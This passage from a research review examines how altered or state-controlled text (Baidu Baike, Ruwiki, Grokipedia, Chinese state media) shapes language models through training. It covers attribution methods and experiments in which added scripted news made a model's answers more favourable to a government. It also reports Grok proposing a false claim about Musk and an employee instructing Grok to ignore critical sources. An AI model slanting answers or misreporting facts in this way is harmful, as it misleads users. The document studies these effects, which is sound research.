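This method probably exaggerates a source's influence. Zhao and colleagues stopped when the model predicted the unwanted text no better than a shuffled version of it. A model trained on everything except Wikipedia would still predict an encyclopedia article much better than scrambled words. Matlin and colleagues add that forgetting can damage related knowledge and can be incomplete, because the suppressed behaviour may return when a model trains on unrelated facts.

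### Estimating influence from individual documents

Data attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. Most compare gradients. If a training document and a test question push the parameters in similar directions, the document probably made the model's answer more likely. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text.

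Many of the passages that their method ranked as influential did not state the fact in question. Some reinforced a general expectation, such as which names or countries are common answers to a certain type of question. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. The two agreed more closely in larger models and after longer training. Confirming the estimates by removing passages and retraining was impractical, so Chang and colleagues trained the finished model on each influential passage for one more step and measured the change in its answer.

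*Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how animal-welfare advocates' edits to Wikipedia influence a model. It uses a small set of 236 training documents and an attribution method that follows influence through the whole of training. The edits influenced the model's answers about animal welfare, but not its answers to general questions about the same companies and politicians. This pattern held for all five orders in which the researchers presented the documents. The most influential edits were concrete, such as dated promises by supermarkets and restaurants. An altered encyclopedia might therefore change a model's account of a disputed event without changing much else that it says about the people involved.

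Attribution becomes less reliable when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, a widely used method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

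The standard training objective causes part of the problem. Its gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a model gives a fact 99% probability, a document that states it produces almost no gradient and seems unimportant, even if it helped to teach the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored only the most relevant tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This correction does not by itself predict what would happen if all the documents behind a fact were removed together.

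That prediction is what source influence requires, and the usual methods handle it by addition. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) gives a standard formula for the influence of a document *D* on an output *A*:

*I*(*A*, *D*) = Σᵢ *g*ᵢᵀ *H*⁻¹ Σⱼ *g*ⱼ,

where the sums run over the tokens *i* of the output and *j* of the document, each *g* is a token's gradient, and *H* describes how the training error curves around the model's current parameters. Extending the second sum to every article gives an estimate for a whole encyclopedia. The estimate assumes that each article's effect stays the same whatever happens to the others.

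This assumption fails when facts are repeated. Suppose ten passages state a fact, and each independently has a 50% chance of teaching it to the model. The model then learns the fact with a probability of 99.9%. Removing any one passage lowers this by only 0.1 percentage points, so adding the ten separate effects predicts a total drop of about 1 point. Removing all ten would actually lower the probability to zero. If the encyclopedia supplied three of the passages, removing it would lower the probability by 0.7 points, more than twice the 0.3 points that addition predicts.

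Adding up the effects of individual passages can also overstate their combined effect. If a model needs at least ten passages to learn a fact and has exactly ten, removing any one of them prevents it from learning the fact. If three of the ten come from an encyclopedia, each would seem to have a 100-point effect, for a total of 300 points, although removing all three could have an effect of only 100 points. The experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which learning dropped abruptly below a certain frequency, suggest that real models can behave similarly.

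Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which researchers ranked documents in a real training corpus by their estimated contribution to a small model's toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had mixed toxic passages with common words and stray tokens in harmless documents, and targeting small clusters of tokens worked much better.

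Replacing a source adds another complication, because the new passages compete with the originals that remain. If an encyclopedia supplies three of ten passages about a date, removing it leaves seven that agree, while replacing it leaves seven for the original date and three for a new one. The outcome may then depend on whether the model gives the encyclopedia's version extra weight. Scores calculated from the original documents don't cover the new text, so a researcher would also have to calculate gradients for the altered articles.

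## Corpus comparisons: Baidu Baike, Ruwiki and Grokipedia

The training experiments used alterations that researchers designed. Baidu Baike in China, Ruwiki in Russia, and Grokipedia, which a language model writes, show what alterations look like in practice. Some readers already use each of these encyclopedias instead of Wikipedia, and each could also replace it in a training mixture.

### Baidu Baike and the word-vector test

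The Chinese search company Baidu runs Baidu Baike under state censorship. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that contributors must register their real names and that every edit is reviewed before it appears. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders and the military, contributors may cite only government outlets such as the *People's Daily*. Some subjects have no page, including the "June 4th Incident", the suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. When the researchers tried to create a page about Wu'erkaixi, a leader of those protests, the site returned an error.

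Censorship has also weakened Chinese Wikipedia, the alternative to Baidu Baike. Earlier research cited by Yang and Roberts found that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, people outside the mainland also contributed less, because they had fewer readers to write for. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its size attracted developers of Chinese language software, including Baidu's own team, which used it to train ERNIE, an early language model. The team also used Chinese Wikipedia, so Baidu Baike supplemented Wikipedia in the training data rather than replacing it.

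Yang and Roberts compared the two encyclopedias using word vectors, a technique that predates today's language models. A word vector is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that represents a word based on the words that appear near it. "Purse" and "handbag" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar. Developers used to download ready-made vectors and build other software on top of them. Yang and Roberts used two published sets that another team had produced with the same program, one from Baidu Baike and one from Chinese Wikipedia. Each set used only text from its encyclopedia, which therefore had an effective weight of 100%.

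They then measured whether political words were closer to favourable or unfavourable words. Closeness here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score of a target word *t* is

*s*(*t*) = mean cos(*t*, favourable words) − mean cos(*t*, unfavourable words).

If "election" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the favourable words and 0.10 with the unfavourable ones, it would score 0.20. The researchers averaged the scores of all the target words on a subject and compared the encyclopedias:

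effect size = (mean *s* in Baidu Baike − mean *s* in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of *s*.

A negative result means Baidu Baike's associations are less favourable. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

They did this with two pairs of word lists. One pair followed the contrast Chinese propaganda draws between China and Western democracies, with words for stability and prosperity in one list and words for chaos and decline in the other. The second pair came from a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

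| Subject | Stability against chaos | General positive against negative |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

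Yang and Roberts had predicted that the differences would be negative for the first five subjects and positive for the rest. Fourteen of the 20 results matched the prediction with a p-value of 0.05 or less, meaning random reshuffling of the vectors seldom produced a difference as large. The differences were about as large as those between Wikipedia and the *People's Daily*, where the figures for the Communist Party were 1.39 and 1.22.

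The main exception is the people whom the Party denounces, for whom the two word lists gave opposite results. The researchers suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people to produce reliable vectors. Of the 18 people they checked, 12 had more page links on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller. Leaving people out of a corpus may therefore give a model weak associations with them instead of hostile ones.

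#### The headline test

To test whether these differences affected a practical task, Yang and Roberts trained three kinds of classifier to label news headlines as positive or negative. They used the same 5,000 hand-labelled general headlines each time and changed only the word vectors. They then tested the classifiers on 12,669 Google News headlines, each containing at least one of 182 political target words. The main results leave out neutral headlines, which were harder to label consistently.

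Overall accuracy barely depended on the encyclopedia. The best classifier scored 82.8% with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, and the other two classifiers' scores differed by about half a point. But the classifiers made different errors depending on which vectors they used. With Baidu Baike's, all three rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. They also tended to rate headlines about democracy and elections more negatively, though not every classifier showed a clear difference. For example, people had labelled as positive a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. One classifier labelled it positive with Wikipedia's vectors and negative with Baidu Baike's.

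Wikipedia's vectors also caused political errors. The model using them rated a headline asking whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" as positive, while people and the model using Baidu Baike's vectors rated it negative. Large differences between the vectors did not always lead to a clear difference in performance on the headline test. The Communist Party had the largest effect sizes of any subject, but the researchers could not rule out that the two encyclopedias performed the same on headlines about it.

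This is the closest published result to a direct test of corpus substitution. It shows what one would expect from a selective rewrite, with almost no change on average but a clear change on the affected subjects. A developer choosing between the two sets of vectors by accuracy alone would have picked Baidu Baike's.

Yang and Roberts stress that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Baidu Baike has its own contributors, and censorship affects who volunteers and what they know as well as what reviewers delete. Nobody knows what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain. This limits conclusions about censorship more than conclusions about substitution, because a developer who swaps one encyclopedia for the other gets all the differences at once.

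The age of the technique is a bigger obstacle. These vectors were trained on a single encyclopedia, whereas a language model is trained on an encyclopedia along with trillions of tokens from other sources, some of which contradict it. A word vector also combines every use of a word into one list of numbers, while a language model can use the surrounding sentence as context. Yang and Roberts thought that models such as BERT and ERNIE would probably show similar differences, but did not test any. Evidence about current Chinese-language systems comes mainly from audits of their answers, which cannot isolate the encyclopedia's effect.

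### Ruwiki and the changes to Russian Wikipedia

Ruwiki allows a cleaner comparison because it began with articles copied from Russian Wikipedia. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched it in June 2023. To find what its editors had changed, Trokhymovych and colleagues used the numbers that MediaWiki, the software behind both sites, assigns to every saved version of an article.

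For each of 1,925,452 articles, they looked for Ruwiki's latest version in Wikipedia's edit history. If it was there, Ruwiki had an exact copy, even if Wikipedia's editors had since updated the original. If it was not, they compared Ruwiki's current text with the last version the two sites shared. This kept ordinary updates to Wikipedia from looking like alterations by Ruwiki. It also avoided the problem that Yang and Roberts faced, since Ruwiki's editors made all the changes found between the shared version and Ruwiki's current text.

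Ruwiki had exact copies of 97.33% of the articles compared. Another 0.92% were unavailable there because they had been deleted or access was limited, and an unusually high share of these concerned the United States. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 1.75%, or 33,664 articles. Just over half of those had changes to the text, and the rest only to elements such as references, categories and formatting.

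The editors concentrated on popular articles. The 0.96% of articles with altered text accounted for about 9.6% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, so they were viewed roughly ten times as often as the average article. A random sample of 100 articles would still have a 38% chance of containing no altered text.

Most of the political changes concerned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both countries. They often replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", the name Russia uses. They removed mentions of Ukraine's parliament from more than 2,300 articles. They also deleted many references to Ukrainian government websites and added references to Russian ones and to the administrations of occupied territories.

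The researchers sorted the changes by topic by having the language model GPT-4o mini summarise each edit in at most 40 words, then grouping similar summaries. Of the edits they classified, 24% reassigned occupied territory to Russia, 11% changed terminology, such as removing "invasion" and "war", and 8% changed statements about sanctions. Many others were routine updates to page data or added legal labels to articles about medicines. These percentages are approximate, because the same model wrote the summaries, named the groups and judged how well each edit fitted its group.

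The territorial changes resemble the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments because the editors applied one substitution across many articles. Russian state media use the same names, so other Russian-language text in a training mixture might reinforce the new version instead of contradicting it.

Ruwiki's editors may have been paid staff. They made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% for Russian Wikipedia. But Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may live in a wider range of time zones, which could explain part of the difference.

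The data covers only Ruwiki's first months, from May to September 2023, and leaves out pages that Ruwiki's editors created from scratch. Those pages could introduce a different kind of change, since Prospect reports that Ruwiki draws on the Great Russian Encyclopedia, a descendant of the official Soviet one. Medeyko has announced a plan to use Ruwiki's data for language models, but this doesn't show that any model has been trained on it. Yandex's report on rewriting Russian-language encyclopedias doesn't show this either, because it doesn't name them.

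### Grokipedia and the plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk's AI company xAI owns Grokipedia and also trains language models. Its model Grok writes and revises the encyclopedia's articles. Musk announced a broader version of the project in June 2025, after a week of complaints about Grok's answers. According to Axios, he said xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result.

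In September, according to Fortune (2025), Musk said Grok would examine a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected page. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a way to clean Grok's training data, and quotes Musk as saying it also applied to books, PDFs and websites. If xAI did this and trained on the new versions instead of the originals, it would be replacing far more of the corpus than one encyclopedia.

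Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of them within three days and compared them with that week's English Wikipedia. The entries matched about 12% of Wikipedia's articles, but those articles received 69% of its page views.

#### How much came from Wikipedia

About 56% of Grokipedia's entries had a notice saying that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis split the articles on both sites into short passages, converted each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the matching passages were, with 1 meaning identical. Entries with the notice averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. Some entries without the notice were also copies. One on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical "Commissioned on 1996".

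Articles on controversial subjects had changed more. Of 2,056 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93.1% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all entries. The controversial articles had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest. For example, Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States described a history of partisan newspapers and professional journalism, whereas Grokipedia's began with a "left-liberal slant" in the mainstream press.

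These averages can miss small but important changes. Replacing "invasion" with "operation", as an editor at Ruwiki might, would hardly alter a passage's vector. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge this limit. One of them works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though they did the research independently of it.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, studied which Wikipedia articles xAI selected and which of those it rewrote. With other features held equal, an article with few views had a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia, and one with very many views had an 83% chance. Articles with more references and more recent disputes between editors were more likely to be rewritten. The researchers treated every entry with the notice as unchanged, which is not quite right, because Triedman and Mantzarlis found that those entries had public logs of edits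 by Grok.

Hadad and colleagues also extracted who did what to whom from 395 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The overall pattern was much the same in both encyclopedias, and more than three-quarters of the people and organisations received similar treatment. The differences were concentrated in a few places. The opening sections of Grokipedia's entries on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and some other political figures contained more praise and less about controversy than Wikipedia's.

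#### What Grokipedia cites

At launch, Grokipedia's articles cited about twice as many sources as the matching Wikipedia articles, but a smaller share of Grokipedia's sources were reliable by either of the two standards Triedman and Mantzarlis used.

| Measure at launch | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
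| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to websites that score at least 0.6 out of 1 in outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Musk's supporters could object to the first three rows because they rely on the judgments of Wikipedia's editors, which are part of what he disputes. The last row combines ratings by other groups and shows the same pattern. However, both standards leave most citations unrated. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither in the matching articles.

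More than 1,000 Grokipedia citations led to conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from its reply appeared in his Grokipedia entry. If xAI trained Grok on that entry, Grok would learn from its own earlier answer, with a citation that made it look like independent evidence.

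A newer comparison, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), reached a different result on the number of sources. It examined 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles and their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026. The Grokipedia articles were longer, averaging about 11,800 words compared with 10,200, but had fewer citations, 258 compared with 337. News reports made up 30.9% of Grokipedia's citations and 43.5% of Wikipedia's, while academic works made up about 10% and 27%. The share of posts and other user-generated content was nearly five times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

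The two studies also seem to disagree about academic sources, since Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites. Much of this disagreement probably comes from their methods. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified each citation by the website it led to, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work itself, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. The newer study also covers only heavily edited articles, which may have unusually good sourcing on Wikipedia, and it postdates a large revision of Grokipedia. Its categories describe types of source, not their accuracy, and some are hard to tell apart. Two human coders agreed on only 30% of a sample of citations that two language models had classified differently.

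#### Is Wikipedia biased?

Musk presents Grokipedia as a correction to Wikipedia's bias. He has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and The Decoder reports that he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On this view, Wikipedia is already a slanted reference corpus, and a model trained on it inherits the slant. Replacing Wikipedia with a more accurate edition would still be corpus substitution.

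Some evidence supports his complaint. Fortune cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians with more positive sentiment than right-leaning ones. The institute called this "suggestive evidence" of bias. It doesn't prove bias, because sentiment can differ when the underlying events or the available sources differ, even if editors treat everyone alike.

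Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Greenstein and Zhu as showing that Wikipedia is no more biased than encyclopedias written by experts. This is evidence against the claim that open editing makes Wikipedia unusually partisan, but both kinds of encyclopedia could still lean the same way. Wikipedia also relies heavily on news reports, so a slant shared across the press could reach it through its citations.

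Grokipedia could be biased even if Wikipedia leans left. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Vlahos and others in which language models rated Grokipedia's biographies of politicians as more ideologically biased than Wikipedia's. Those models may have their own biases, including some learned from Wikipedia. The Decoder also reported that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said nobody had authorised it.

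Errors are easier to judge than slant. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, checked the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 or so words and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600, including seven he thought the model had invented outright. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. This is a tiny sample, but Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also found that Grokipedia's problems appeared where it differed from Wikipedia, though its articles were often almost entirely copied. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, traced several inaccuracies to the model's uncritical use of poor sources.

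Grokipedia does some things better than Wikipedia. Adair, who created PolitiFact and teaches journalism, found that it adds facts and context that Wikipedia often lacks, drawn from obscure parts of the web, and that it can supply balance where an article needs it. Wikipedia's article about him dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis cite a Canadian actress whose Wikipedia career section was little more than a list of films in one long sentence. Grokipedia replaced it with a readable summary and a table. Training on an edition like this could improve a model's knowledge of neglected subjects while making it less accurate on others.

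Grokipedia may also be changing Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that Leung and Strumpf followed 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more. This suggests that an altered edition can draw attention to weaknesses in the original, though more editing need not make the original more accurate.

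#### The revision, the halt and the restart

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. They can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects, and Grok also proposes changes itself. Columbia Journalism Review reported that on 31 January 2026, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch of the files released the day before mentioned him several times.

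DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs that the site was rewritten en masse on 14 March 2026 and that editing then stopped completely. They examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found almost no decisions after 24 April. About 480 pages with archived copies from before and after that date had unchanged text. The site had grown to more than 6 million articles by then, but its entry on SpaceX did not mention the company's June stock market launch. By August, more than 13,000 suggestions were awaiting review.

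Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site CHIP Online, reports that Grok was again checking some entries and processing readers' suggestions. Quality problems remained after the restart, and Adair still found many articles out of date in November.

These events make the date of a copy unusually important to a developer. The March rewrite could make copies from February and April 2026 differ across much of the encyclopedia, while copies from May and August should be nearly identical. The public edit log is an unreliable record of the differences. DiResta and Robertson found that the March rewrite caused the site to relabel many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the changes still seemed to be in the text. Nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales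 had this problem. A provenance record built from that log would be wrong about how the article got its present wording.

#### Citation by chatbots and use in training

Other companies' chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in tests by The Guardian. Outlook Business' *Is Grokipedia Replacing Wikipedia?* adds that GPT-5.2 cited it on obscure subjects, such as links between Iran's government and a telephone company, but not on well-known disputes such as the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, quoting The Verge, reports that systems from Google, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity have also cited it.

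AI systems still cite Grokipedia much less than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing data company Ahrefs, which counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems and 25 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70.

A citation usually means that the chatbot found the page by searching the web while it was answering, so it does not show that the page was in the training data. A chatbot can cite an article that xAI published the same day, even if the model's training ended before Grokipedia existed.

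Missing citations are harder to interpret. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* describes answers that seemed to come from Grokipedia but did not list it as a source. The answer alone does not show whether the system found the Grokipedia page and did not cite it, found another site that repeated the claim, or learned the claim in training.

xAI has the clearest motive to train on Grokipedia, since Musk described exactly that kind of retraining before the site opened. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that Grok's training data is undisclosed, and xAI does not appear to have said publicly whether Grokipedia is in it. Even a confirmation would leave open which version xAI used, and this would not be corpus substitution if Wikipedia stayed in the mixture.

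Other developers could train on Grokipedia without deciding to. Crawlers can collect its pages from the open web, and Triedman and Mantzarlis have released almost the whole launch edition as a dataset. Deduplication like Olmo 3's could then keep a Grokipedia entry and delete an older web copy of the Wikipedia article it was based on. How often this has happened is unknown.

Testing a model with web search turned off would help only if the questions were carefully chosen. A model's agreement with Grokipedia is weak evidence because so much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia and many of its additions came from other websites. It would be better evidence if the model repeated an error that began with Grok, such as Grokipedia's false claim that Adair won an award from Manhattan College.

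## Audits of deployed models: traces of state-controlled media

An audit of a finished model can rarely show where it learned a claim, because the same claim usually appears on many websites. Research on state-controlled news has done the most to overcome this problem. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies, drawing on an open dataset, a training experiment and tests of commercial chatbots. They conclude that governments already influence models they neither own nor regulate by controlling much of the text that developers collect from the web. No single study proves this, and the researchers base their conclusion on all six together.

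### State-scripted text in a Chinese dataset

The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to scripts issued by China's central government. Both commercial and Communist Party newspapers printed these scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

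They compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One assistant saw signs that the text was copied from one document to the other, or from a shared source, in 86% of the pairs, and the second assistant saw such signs in 95%.

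About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched the state's text. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the topic. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state's text. Only 12% came from known government or news websites, so the official wording had evidently spread far beyond official outlets. The sites with the most matches included one for reading fiction and a machinery manufacturer's site.

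The researchers also report that the matching documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The Wikipedia count includes only pages at Wikipedia's own web address, so it misses copies on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. Neither ratio reflects Wikipedia's share of a finished training mixture, because many developers add its official file separately.

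### Phrases that commercial models could complete

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that AI companies could have removed this text before training. The researchers therefore tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised any of it. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a continuation as a match if the number of character changes needed to turn it into the real one was less than 40% of the longer text's length.

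The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, and each model's rate was at least as high as its rate for 1,000 phrases characteristic of other Chinese web pages. These percentages do not measure how much state media the models memorised overall, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to remember.

A model might also complete a phrase it had never seen if the ending were easy to guess. To check this, Waight and colleagues searched a sample of CulturaX for the different ways each opening continued, and calculated its entropy:

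*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cases with continuation *i*. Entropy is zero if the opening always continues in the same way, and rises as the continuations become more varied. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

Memorisation is good evidence that the models were trained on the wording, but weaker evidence of where the wording came from. One of the phrases was a long slogan about Xi's thought, which could also appear in independent news reports or criticism of the government. The researchers looked for whole articles in the training data by repeating the test with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts. The models could reproduce some of these too.

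### Further training on scripted news

To find out whether such text could change a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with 64,000 examples from a different collection:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
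- general web pages from CulturaX, matched only by length and with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media.

They then taught every version to follow instructions, using mostly English examples, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

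After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The web pages roughly measure the effect of training on any Chinese text, while the ordinary newspaper articles also account for subject matter. Since the government controls those newspapers too, the gap between them and the scripted articles probably understates the full effect of state control.

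The table summarises answers to two of the questions after all 64,000 examples.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government is working to make them fairer |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
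| General web pages | Yes | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The answers to the first question followed the pattern the researchers expected. The answers to the second followed it less clearly, because ordinary state-controlled news led the model to mention faults it had not mentioned before, and general web pages led it to invent a multi-party system. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so many differences could be slight. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated each answer alone, and scripted news still ranked as the most influential collection.

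Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million. Graf and colleagues needed a similar number to produce nearly the full shift in their model's preferences between companies. In both cases, the model had little other text to contradict the new material. A commercial model is trained on far more Chinese text, including criticism of the government, so it might change less.

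The order of training probably also exaggerated the effect. The state's articles came last in pretraining, and text from later in training tends to influence a model more. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese. It recurred in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Training on Chinese articles had the largest effect on answers in Chinese. Among other languages, the effect was strongest in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable to China's government. This difference between languages suggested a way to test commercial models without access to their training data, since a model that had learned from Chinese state media should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English.

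### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that raters could not tell which answer had originally been in Chinese. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

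The researchers repeated the test on more models, using a language model as the judge. The judge rated the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, the percentage was higher for the more capable model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Correcting the judge's results with human ratings changed them little.

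The pattern also appeared with 952 questions and requests mentioning Xi or the Communist Party that real people had written, so it does not depend on the researchers' own wording. Most of these prompts came from ChatGPT conversations, and the rest came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The gap between languages is separate from the direct control a Chinese developer can exert over its model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more favourably about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. An audit of DeepSeek alone could not separate the effect of Chinese web text from the effect of the company's later training, which has to satisfy Chinese regulators.

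### The comparison across 37 countries

People might write more warmly about their own country in their own language even without censorship. If so, the same gap should appear in countries with a free press. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in both English and the national language.

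The models tended to give more favourable answers about countries with less press freedom when asked in the national language than when asked in English. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. This pattern generally held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of press freedom. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so the models were not just more favourable about everything in some languages.

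This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also differ from others in wealth, who writes online, or how well models handle their languages. Post-training can also affect languages unevenly. The link with press freedom makes state control a more plausible explanation than national pride alone, and the training experiment provides a mechanism. But nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never saw state-controlled text.

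Waight and colleagues also acknowledge that their two collections capture only part of China's media control. The collections omit, for example, articles that journalists self-censored and criticism that was never published, so the count of matching documents is probably too low. The articles in the training experiment were under tighter control than most state-influenced text, so the experiment's results may not apply to all such text.

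### Repeats on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the commercial models in it. So the researchers repeated the phrase, language and country tests on newer models. According to Good Authority, the findings held, and GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. In Chinese, the newer models tended to be even more favourable to China than the older ones.

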